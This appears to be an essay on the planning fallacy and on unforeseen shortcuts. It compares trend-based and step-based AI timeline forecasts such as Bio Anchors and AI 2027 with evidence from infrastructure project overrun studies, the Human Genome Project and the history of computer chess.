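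People remember the development of COVID-19 vaccines because it went well. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine against HIV ready for testing in about two years. When regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines 36 years later, they had still not approved one for HIV. A fair estimate of how often shortcuts appear has to include problems like HIV, where researchers tried many routes and none was enough.

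Erdil expected a missing factor to cause delay but couldn't name it. If we accept unnamed obstacles like this one, it would be inconsistent to demand a description of every shortcut. It is still reasonable to worry that a forecaster who can't name a shortcut is inventing room for one. Yudkowsky thinks it is reasonable to suspect that another surprising revolution will come before AGI, but that counting on one with a particular convenient benefit is like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

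The size of the allowance still needs a reason. A forecaster could take a set of similar problems, chosen without looking at how they turned out, and work out what fraction were solved by a method nobody had listed ten years earlier. If the fraction is one in five, a sensible starting estimate for the chance of such a shortcut over the next ten years is about 20%. Someone who wants to use 60% should be able to explain how their problem is different.

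## The view that plans run late but trends need not

The third view, which Kokotajlo defended in the dialogue Habryka hosted, is that step forecasts need a correction for lateness and trend forecasts don't. The transcription team's forecasts show why this might be right. The team's list of steps contains only what its members thought of. Its trend forecast extends a curve in which the best programs' error rate halved every twenty months for five years. During that time, developers must have met bad recordings and wrong assumptions, and some must have found methods they hadn't planned on. The halving time already includes the effects of these surprises, so the team can extend the curve without naming future ones, assuming they keep coming at about the same rate.

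A list of steps can also give too early a date even when every entry is right. Suppose a plan has two independent steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so a planner who adds the medians gets two years. But the chance that both steps are short is only 36%. There is a 48% chance that exactly one is long, for a total of eleven years, so the true median is eleven years. Eli Lifland gave a real example in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview. His median dates for two AI milestones were three years apart, although his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

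### Adding three years or doubling

Kokotajlo and Erdil both allowed for Hofstadter's law in their forecasts of AI. Kokotajlo described his correction as roughly adding three years. Erdil multiplied instead, and thought adding a fixed number of years needed a special reason.

| Original forecast | Add three years | Double |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| 20 years | 23 years | 40 years |

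The two rules differ by only a year on the short forecast but by 17 years on the long one, so we would learn little about which is better from a record of short projects.

Both rules can come from the same formula. Suppose *T* years of a forecast come from a trend and *S* years come from imagined steps, and steps take *k* times as long as people expect. The corrected forecast is *T* + *kS*. If *k* is 2 and the steps make up three years, the correction adds three years, however long the trend part is. If the whole forecast is steps, the correction doubles it. So two people can agree on *k* and still disagree by 17 years about how to correct a 20-year forecast, because they disagree about how much of it is a plan.

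Kokotajlo could easily imagine AI automating remote jobs by 2025, which was two years away, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. He doubled the wait only for fast scenarios because he thought they consisted mostly of imagined steps, while slow ones mostly extended trends. He was open to adding a few more years, but found it very implausible that he should add fifteen.

### Technology lists and cost curves

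In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half had arrived in time. The share was about 80% in computers and communications and below 50% in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to sustained trends of falling cost and rising capability in computers and communications, which made applications in those fields easier to foresee.

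This fits the third view, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Computers and communications both depended on cheaper chips, so they are closer to one success than two. An innovation that missed the deadline may also have been a bad idea that nobody wanted, rather than a delayed one.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on the past costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available in earlier years and compared them with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent and have a typical size *K*, and the forecaster has *m* years of data, the typical error *n* years ahead is *K*√(*n* + *n*²/*m*). The *n* term comes from future shocks, while the *n*²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the slope and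 dominates in very long forecasts.

For example, suppose a cost falls by 10% a year, a typical shock is 15%, and there are 20 years of data. A forecast five years ahead is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, or between three and four years of progress. A forecast 20 years ahead is typically off by a factor of about 2.6, or nine years of progress.

In Farmer and Lafond's model, a trend forecast can miss by a lot, but a technology's cost is as likely to be below the trend as above it. The errors in their historical tests were close to what the model predicted. They left out technologies whose costs were not clearly falling, so their result applies once a trend exists and doesn't show how often a promising technology never develops one.

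### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the trend of falling computing costs to forecast AI in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

The hardware arrived early, but no supercomputer had human-level intelligence in 2010. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that cost about $5 million and could do more than 10 trillion operations a second. By 2017 a graphics card that sold for about $700 could match that speed, though with less precise arithmetic.

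Yudkowsky, in the 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines, treated the forecast as a failure. He argued that we can't infer how much computation an AI will need from the amount in a brain, because the two use it so differently. Cotra judged the forecast much more favorably in 2023, saying that Moravec was "looking super good right now". She thought forecasts based on computing power were the only ones that had come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting. She said it might once have been an even bet whether AI would improve with more computing power or stay uninteresting without deep insights, but the evidence since then strongly favored computing power.

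They were judging different parts of the forecast. The curve did better than Moravec expected, but the level was wrong, partly because it included only the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, which would have taken a machine running at Moravec's 10 trillion a second more than 300 years.

### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

In her 2020 Bio Anchors report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and how quickly the available amount was growing, and used these estimates to work out when enough would be available.

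Nobody knew how much computation an AGI would need, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology. Some started from the computing power of the human brain, and their results depended on whether the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. The largest was the computation done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted the comparisons and combined them.

She based the growth rate on *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If companies use twice as much computing power and a better algorithm needs half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

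Her median date was in the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and its median was 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the growth in effective compute that both models assumed, 3.6-fold a year, with later measurements by Epoch, which put it at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to about 2030.

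A simple calculation gives nearly the same dates as Davidson's model. Effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, that takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years.

| Growth rates used | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 13 |
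| Both measured | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from algorithms. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source, a study of image recognition, found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, which means algorithms became about 68% more efficient each year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not at an AGI, and partly because an AGI might need progress on several problems at once. The models ended up with about 30% a year, while the measured rate was about 200%.

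On the third view, Cotra shouldn't have lowered the measured rate to allow for difficulties that the data might not include. But this was the smaller part of the error. At 68% a year, the calculation in the table would still give about 18 years, much longer than 12. The larger part came from choosing the wrong curve, one based on the easy task of matching a 2012 image program. Later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on hard ones.

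The strange biological comparisons mattered much less than critics expected. The highest and lowest estimates nearly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible comparison, a human brain learning tasks that last hours or days, barely changes the date.

So extending a trend worked well in this case, but the forecast was still about twenty years later than the corrected model's date of 2030, which is itself a forecast even though the growth rates are measured. Cotra's report also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, had pointed out one reason for this overconfidence. The model used single values, rather than ranges, for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency.

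### AI 2027, a trend followed by steps

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, combined both kinds of forecast. In the interview, Lifland explained that they used the trend in AI's *time horizon*, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, to estimate when AI would fully automate coding. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes in half of its attempts.

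They split the path from there to superintelligence into steps. For each step, they guessed how long human researchers would take without AI, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. As Lifland roughly remembered it, getting from superhuman coding to superhuman AI research might take human researchers three years, and AI would make them five times as fast, so the step would take about seven months.

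A large error was in the trend, although the third view would lead us to expect the main error in the steps. In the original model, AI sped up research even before it automated coding, and making researchers twice as fast doubled the rate of progress. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reduced this speedup, which is a large part of why its date for full coding automation was about three to five years later than the original model's.

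Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026, they found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. This correction is multiplicative, like Erdil's, but its multiplier comes from comparing predictions with results. By July, progress was nearer 75% of the predicted pace.

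*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, added a new trend called *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It was added because nobody knew how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace every software engineer at a company. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20, and he thought that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gave a date of May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time, using other figures from the same update.

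| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Date of full coding automation |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift has to reach 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 today | May 2029 |

The 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in an experiment, though METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. All four dates fall within a year and a half of each other, so the simple trend doesn't depend much on which source is right.

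### Allowing for what the model leaves out

A trend model can still have mistakes and missing factors, and Lifland and his two coauthors on the August update treated this possibility differently. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown unknowns. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, moving its median for superhuman coding from December 2028 to 2030, and in August he thought the later date looked more accurate. He made a smaller change this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

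Brendan Halstead also thought unknown unknowns should move the median later. The model gave a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%. To allow for unlisted delays after coding is fully automated, he gave a 25% chance that AI would need at least six more months to match top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Kokotajlo made no such allowance and moved his date one month earlier.

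Their final forecasts for full coding automation had very different tails, according to the August update:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A trend forecast can therefore have a very long late tail. Lifland and Kokotajlo differed by only five months on the early date but by forty years on the late one.

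The next big surprise moved the forecast dates earlier. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

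All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is a harder milestone than full coding automation, for which Lifland's median in August was 2030. His allowance for unknown unknowns had made his forecast later, but the next surprise pointed to an earlier date. The allowance may still prove right, because neither milestone has arrived.

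### When the curve bends

The obvious objection to trend forecasts is that trends change. Suppose a goal is ten years away at the current rate of progress. If the rate halves, the goal will take ten years longer to reach, but if the rate doubles, it will take only five years less. A forecaster who thinks both changes are equally likely should therefore expect an average date more than ten years away, even though a trend forecast has no list of steps to get wrong.

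Recent changes in the pace of AI progress have mostly been accelerations. ryan_greenblatt (2025) found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of working hours requires a little over seven doublings. That would take more than four years at the historical rate and less than three at the 2025 rate.

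In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster rate of AI progress would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had often put his estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one. He predicted that AI would score 23% on a difficult programming benchmark by the end of 2026, well above most other forecasters' predictions, but it reached 53% a year before that date.

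Experts made a similar mistake in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

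Whether a trend will keep accelerating depends on why it sped up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discussed this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of short posts, after METR's November report. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic had simply got the same benefit later. If so, the rate of improvement may have risen only once, whereas it should keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development.

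The answer may not matter much for the next milestone. Lifland and colleagues found that progress at the recent rate, with no further speed-up, would probably produce a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. But that rate is based on a short period, and small errors in it can move the date a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, made this point about exponential trends in general, and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

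The curve could also bend downward for reasons that forecasters already know about. In 2023 Cotra expected companies to increase computing power quickly for a few years by spending more on available chips. After that they would have to build more chip factories and data centers, and growth would slow. Lifland gave a similar reason for the long tail of his forecast, since neither computing power nor the number of researchers can keep growing at its present rate through the 2030s. (How growth in effort affects the tail is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

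### From a test score to a useful system

Even a reliable trend in benchmark scores may not be enough to forecast a product, because turning a high score into a product involves steps that people have to imagine. In 2023 Cotra gave the example of self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough five to ten years earlier, except in rare or hostile conditions. Making them work in those conditions took much larger systems and a lot of tinkering.

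Kokotajlo admitted he had underestimated this kind of work. He had assumed that at least one company would take the fastest route to AGI, and said he had basically fallen for the planning fallacy. But he thought the mistake moved his dates by only a few years, because it didn't change how much computing power an AGI would need. He also expected AI to do much of the remaining work by the time it could replace a remote engineer.

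The same disagreement came up after METR's November report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly toward earlier dates for the full automation of AI research, because AI was already helping more than he had expected and was improving faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that this is little evidence about the next step, from automating AI research to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. That step may depend on data from other kinds of work, which AI companies can't produce by doing research faster.

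ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimated how much such a step could matter by changing the November model. In this version, an improvement first has to work in a small experiment, then carry over to a large one, and then be useful for real tasks. If AI gets better at judging real usefulness as fast as it gets better at the rest, it matches top experts in June 2027. If it improves at that judgment only a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029. The twenty-month difference comes entirely from a rate that is hard to measure, because usefulness in real work doesn't show up directly in a test score.

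## What project records show

If unplanned events help projects as often as they hurt them, the records of finished projects should contain many good surprises. Builders usually write down what they expect a project to cost and how many people will use it, so economists have compared plans with results for thousands of roads, dams and power plants.

### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

The Karnaphuli paper mill opened in 1953 in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, to pulp bamboo from the forests upriver. A few years later the bamboo flowered and died, as it does only once every 50 to 70 years. Hirschman (1967) explained in *The principle of the hiding hand* that this variety supplied about 85% of the mill's raw material. The dead bamboo fell apart when workers floated it down the river, and new shoots needed several years to grow to a usable size.

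The mill's managers imported pulp at first, which was expensive. Then they organized the collection of bamboo from villages all over East Pakistan, cut other kinds of timber, and started searching for fast-growing species to plant. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

Hirschman suggested that most projects come with both unsuspected threats and unsuspected remedies. People underestimate the difficulty of a task, but they also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so the two errors can cancel out. He called this the *Hiding Hand*, as if a hand hid the difficulties from planners for their own good.

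Suppose planners expect a mill to cost $100 million and earn $120 million. Problems they haven't foreseen will add $40 million to the cost, and a solution nobody has thought of will add $50 million to the earnings.

| What the planners know about | Expected cost | Expected earnings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $120 million | Build |
| Only the trouble | $140 million | $120 million | Don't build |
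| Both | $140 million | $170 million | Build |

Planners who know about neither surprise make the same choice as planners who know about both. Only those who know about just one choose wrongly. But if the solution adds just $10 million, planners who know about neither still build the mill and lose $10 million. Whether ignorance helps depends on how large the unexpected solutions usually are.

Hirschman also thought the trouble had to come late, after people had committed too much money and prestige to abandon the project. A British groundnut scheme in East Africa and a hydroelectric station in Uganda had similar financial problems in their early years. The groundnut scheme's backers gave up quickly, but Uganda's electricity board already had a dam, so it built power lines and found new customers in Kenya.

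Little of Hirschman's theory is about finishing early. His other examples include an irrigation project in Peru and a pasture project in Uruguay, both of which became more valuable because of long delays. Most of his remedies rescue projects that a hidden obstacle has already delayed and are not shortcuts, so a forecaster could accept the whole theory and still expect projects to be late.

### How Hirschman chose his cases

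Hirschman based the principle on 11 projects financed by the World Bank. He chose only projects that had been operating for several years, which left out any that had collapsed early.

Bent Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, used later research in Hirschman's archives to show that the selection went further than this. Many of the managers Hirschman interviewed told him their projects had failed. When a colleague pointed out that he discussed only cases in which people had underestimated their abilities, Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes. He didn't tell his readers this, although the essay warns that one has to be "rather lucky" to meet only problems one can solve.

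Even the paper mill is a doubtful example. Flyvbjerg (2018) notes in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that Lavagnon Ika, who defends the Hiding Hand, called the mill "a disastrous development failure".

### Testing the idea on 2,062 projects

Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects at the University of Oxford, published the first systematic test of the Hiding Hand in 2016. He and his colleagues had spent twenty years collecting data on 2,062 projects of eight types in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013.

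Flyvbjerg divided each project's actual construction cost by the estimate made when the decision to build was taken, adjusting for inflation. To measure benefits, he divided actual use in the first year, such as traffic on a road or electricity from a power plant, by the forecast. If Hirschman was right that unexpected benefits typically outweigh unexpected costs, the benefit ratio should usually be higher than the cost ratio.

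| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual use ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |

The average rail project cost 40% more than planned and attracted 34% fewer passengers. In all eight project types, the ratio of actual to forecast costs was higher than the ratio of actual to forecast benefits, and on average no type was used more than forecast. First-year use is a reasonable basis for judging a project because Flyvbjerg found that projects with a poor first year rarely caught up. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year.

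Some projects behaved as Hirschman described. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher than forecast. Flyvbjerg found this pattern in about one project in five. In the other four, the extra benefits didn't make up for the extra costs. Only 327 of the projects had records of both cost and use, so the one-in-five figure comes from a much smaller sample than the averages.

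The test also counts some good outcomes as bad ones. Suppose a bridge is expected to cost $100 million and bring $300 million in benefits, but it costs 20% more and brings 15% more benefits. Its net benefit rises from $200 million to $225 million, yet it counts against Hirschman because its costs rose by a larger percentage than its benefits. This could affect the one-in-five figure, but it can't explain the averages, since average benefits were lower than planned in every type of project.

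More seriously for our question, an overrun doesn't have to come from a surprise. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote about a transit terminal that was roughly $300 million over budget. He said everyone had always known the estimate was too low, and that people would never approve anything if they knew the real cost from the start.

Flyvbjerg found no clear trend in cost overruns among 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011. If overruns came only from unforeseen obstacles, we might expect them to have shrunk over eighty years as builders learned to anticipate more of those obstacles. Newer projects may be harder, but optimism and deliberately low estimates explain the lack of improvement more easily.

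### The replies to Flyvbjerg

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that Flyvbjerg had tested the wrong thing. Flyvbjerg had used cost–benefit analysis to reject the Hiding Hand, an idea Hirschman invented partly to criticize that method. Ika instead judged each project's management and its result separately. A badly managed project with a good result counted as a case of the Hiding Hand, and one that failed at both counted as a case of the planning fallacy. Among 161 World Bank projects, Ika found about four times as many Hiding Hand cases as planning fallacy cases (13% compared with 3.1%).

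These figures come from project supervisors, who each rated a project from memory on a seven-point scale. Flyvbjerg argued that people remember their own projects too favorably. He also objected that Ika counted scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so that even random answers would produce more successes than failures.

The uneven scale can't explain the whole result. If supervisors had answered both questions at random, 4/7 of the answers to each would have counted as success. About 24% of projects would have looked like the Hiding Hand (3/7 × 4/7) and 18% like the planning fallacy (3/7 × 3/7). The ratio would be 4 to 3, much less than Ika's 4 to 1. Supervisors' favorable memories could account for the rest.

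Ika and Flyvbjerg reached opposite conclusions, but Ika found the Hiding Hand in a smaller share of projects than Flyvbjerg did. Neither result supports Hirschman's claim that the Hiding Hand is typical. They mainly disagree about how often projects go badly, which Ika put at 3% of projects and Flyvbjerg at 80%.

Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, conceded that Hirschman had argued the case poorly, but thought Flyvbjerg was too quick to dismiss it. Room wanted to count a project's wider effects on development, such as new businesses along a railway. Flyvbjerg answered with a review of transport projects which found that these effects, where they exist, typically add 10–20% to the benefits. Even adding 20% to the average rail project's benefits would raise them only from 66% of the forecast to 79%.

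*A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023), a later study of 43 dams, supports Hirschman more clearly. It assessed the dams over an assumed 40 years of operation instead of only the first year, and valued each dam's electricity at what it would have cost to generate the same amount from fossil fuels. On average, costs were 1.52 times their estimates and benefits were 1.89 times theirs. Of the 23 dams that went more than 10% over budget, 14 were still worth more than they cost.

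Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credit this to the ingenuity of the dams' managers, but their method can't distinguish ingenuity from luck. If oil prices rise, a dam's electricity becomes more valuable by their measure even if its managers do nothing. They also count a dam as a case of the Hiding Hand if its planners expected a very large profit and an overrun only reduced it. Still, the study is good evidence that benefits can far exceed a forecast, and that measuring them in the first year may miss this.

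### When the goal can move

Researchers can change what they are trying to make, which most bridge builders can't. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), an early RAND Corporation study, begins with the remark that almost everyone has heard stories of important inventions made by accident. To find out how common such luck is, we need records of ordinary development programs, and the best early records are for weapons.

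In another RAND study, *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness*, Dews, Smith and colleagues (1979) found that US weapons programs in the 1970s typically ran just over 10% behind schedule and about 20% over budget. These programs kept to schedule at least as well as a group of programs from the 1960s. Their delays were proportionally much smaller than those in the experiment by Buehler and colleagues, where students took 64% longer than they expected.

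One possible reason is that a program can finish on time by delivering less. Suppose the air force orders a missile with a range of 1,000 km, due in five years, and after five years it flies 800 km. With the same technical trouble, the program is on time if the air force accepts this missile, but 40% late if it insists on the full range and the engineers need two more years.

Customers can also delay projects by changing their minds. Managers of US military programs have attributed a 20% schedule slip to unplanned changes in budgets and requirements. These changes may surprise the engineers, but they are little evidence of how hard the technology was to develop. A mathematical conjecture is different because nobody can change what counts as a proof.

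### Two projects that finished early

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. Its scientists announced in April 2003 that they had finished, more than two years early.

Faster sequencing machines made the Human Genome Project's early finish possible. The planners had listed better machines as a factor but were unsure how much the machines would improve, so this was a known unknown. They had not planned for a competitor. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome in three years by a quicker method, and the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003.

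Sequencing also repeats one task many times, so a single improvement speeds up all the remaining work. Suppose a laboratory expects to work at a steady rate for 15 years, and after nine years gets machines that are three times as fast. It completes the remaining six years of work in two and finishes after 11 years. A bridge builder who gets a faster way to lay asphalt saves time only on the road surface.

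But whether the project finished early depends on what counts as finished. The 2003 sequence covered about 92% of the genome. Most of the rest was long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read, and scientists didn't fill them in until the early 2020s. If the goal had been to read every letter, the project would have been more than fifteen years late.

Along with the mRNA technique and the parallel work described earlier, the epidemic itself sped up the first COVID-19 vaccines by shortening their trials. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited more than 40,000 volunteers and planned their final analysis for when 164 had caught the disease. Infections rose steeply in the autumn of 2020, and the companies had enough cases in less than four months. If infections had been half as common, the same trial might have taken nearly twice as long.

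Like Hirschman's cases, these two prove that a project can gain from events outside its plan, but not that this is common.

### Solar farms and nuclear plants

Repetition also seems to matter in construction. In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) describes a program he helped plan that built 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal and finished years ahead of schedule. Its builders used three basic designs, depending on the slope of the mountain. They could apply what they learned from one school to the next and try out a design on a few schools before using it everywhere, whereas the builder of a single large dam has to get it right the first time.

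Flyvbjerg later looked for this effect in a larger set of records, with Budzier and Christodoulou. Their paper, *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), compares the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. It calls a project modular if it consists of repeated standard units, as a solar farm consists of solar cells. The table gives some of the results.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
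|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Defense | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

These averages can give the wrong impression of a typical project. Only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects cost more than planned, so almost half came in on or under budget, even though the average overrun was about 52%. Bernhardsson found the same pattern in software, where a few extreme cases raised the average. Nearly half of the sample is IT projects, and *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) also found that their median overrun is close to zero. It attributes the extreme cases to interactions between the many parts of a large system. The overruns in these records are strongly skewed, so the high average doesn't mean that most of the forecasts were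 optimistic.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured the tails by fitting a formula to the projects that went over budget. In this formula, the chance that a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is proportional to *x*^(−α), so a larger α means a thinner tail. They found an α of 2.63 for modular projects and 0.97 for all the others.

Of 1,000 modular projects that cost at least twice their estimate, the formula implies that about 160 will cost at least four times the estimate and only two will cost at least twenty times. Of 1,000 other projects that cost at least twice their estimate, it implies that about 510 will cost at least four times the estimate and 107 will cost at least twenty times.

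When α is 1 or less, the average in the formula is infinite. The average of a sample then never settles down, because sooner or later a new project is so extreme that it pulls the average up again. A value of 0.97 is too close to 1 for us to be sure that the average for real projects is infinite. The heavy-tailed forecast 5/(5 + *t*) from earlier behaves in almost the same way, since for long waits it is roughly proportional to *t*^(−1). Modular projects have a thinner tail, but it is still heavy by the earlier definition, because their chance of a large overrun falls as a power of its size and not exponentially.

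The comparison also has a weakness similar to the one Flyvbjerg found in Hirschman's work. Nobody has a good way to measure how modular a project is, so he and his colleagues ranked the 23 types by average overrun and classified the best four (solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines) as modular. They give reasons for each choice, but a group chosen for small overruns will probably have a thinner tail whether or not modularity is the cause. Pipelines also account for 437 of the 612 modular projects, and solar farms for only 41. The difference between solar and nuclear power is large enough to take seriously, but the exact exponents are much less reliable.

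### From construction to research

Construction records are most useful for the parts of research that resemble construction. A physicist who wants to know when a new particle accelerator will open can learn a lot from the records of tunnels and power plants. A team sequencing a thousand similar genomes can expect its work to go more like building a solar farm, with early mistakes it can correct later.

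Most of the records are about cost, though, and a forecaster wants a date. Cost and schedule are only loosely related. Williamson cites an estimate that the correlation between schedule and cost variances in weapons programs is 0.57, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). An α of 0.97 for costs therefore doesn't give us an α for arrival times.

The records also begin late, because Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the decision to build, and by then the builders have usually chosen their method. Someone forecasting a proof or a cure often doesn't know which method will work. Much of the uncertainty in research, and many of the chances to find a better method, come before the stage where construction records begin.

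Records of finished projects can miss both hidden obstacles and shortcuts. If an obstacle makes the backers give up, the project never gets a completion date. A shortcut can have the same effect. Suppose the transcription team's university had set up the dictionary as a separate two-year project, then canceled it when the new speech model appeared. The university's records would contain one more abandoned project, even though the team got the program it wanted three years early. We would see the early arrival only if someone had kept a record of the problem as well as the projects meant to solve it.

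## AI problems that yielded to general methods

For chess, unlike most research goals, we have many forecasts, because programmers and players spent forty years guessing when a computer would beat the world champion.

### Chess

In 1957, Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell forecast a computer champion within ten years. In the speech, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, they said computers could handle problems with a known method of calculation but had made little headway on problems that need judgment. They expected this to change soon, because researchers were learning how people solve such problems by rules of thumb and could program computers to do the same.

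Hofstadter thought much more was missing. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the book that contains Hofstadter's law, he speculated that a program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 conference couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

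Search worked for chess. A chess program tries each legal move, each reply, each reply to that, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions, for example by counting pieces and checking how exposed the kings are, and chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

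Each extra half-move of depth, called a *ply*, multiplies the work by about 35, the number of legal moves in a typical position. Skipping lines already found to be worse than an alternative reduces that factor to about 6 at best. One contributor to Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), an online discussion among programmers and players, said an extra ply was worth about 200 rating points. (A player with a 200-point lead scores about 76%.) Moravec's *Figure from ROBOT* (1998) estimates that the number of move sequences machines could explore grew ten-millionfold between 1956 and 1997. Since 6^9 is about ten million, that growth allows nine more plies, or 1,800 points. Ratings actually rose about 1,900 points, from 800 to just over 2,700. The match is partly luck, because Moravec also credits better scoring of positions and libraries of openings and endings, but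 it suggests how much speed alone could add.

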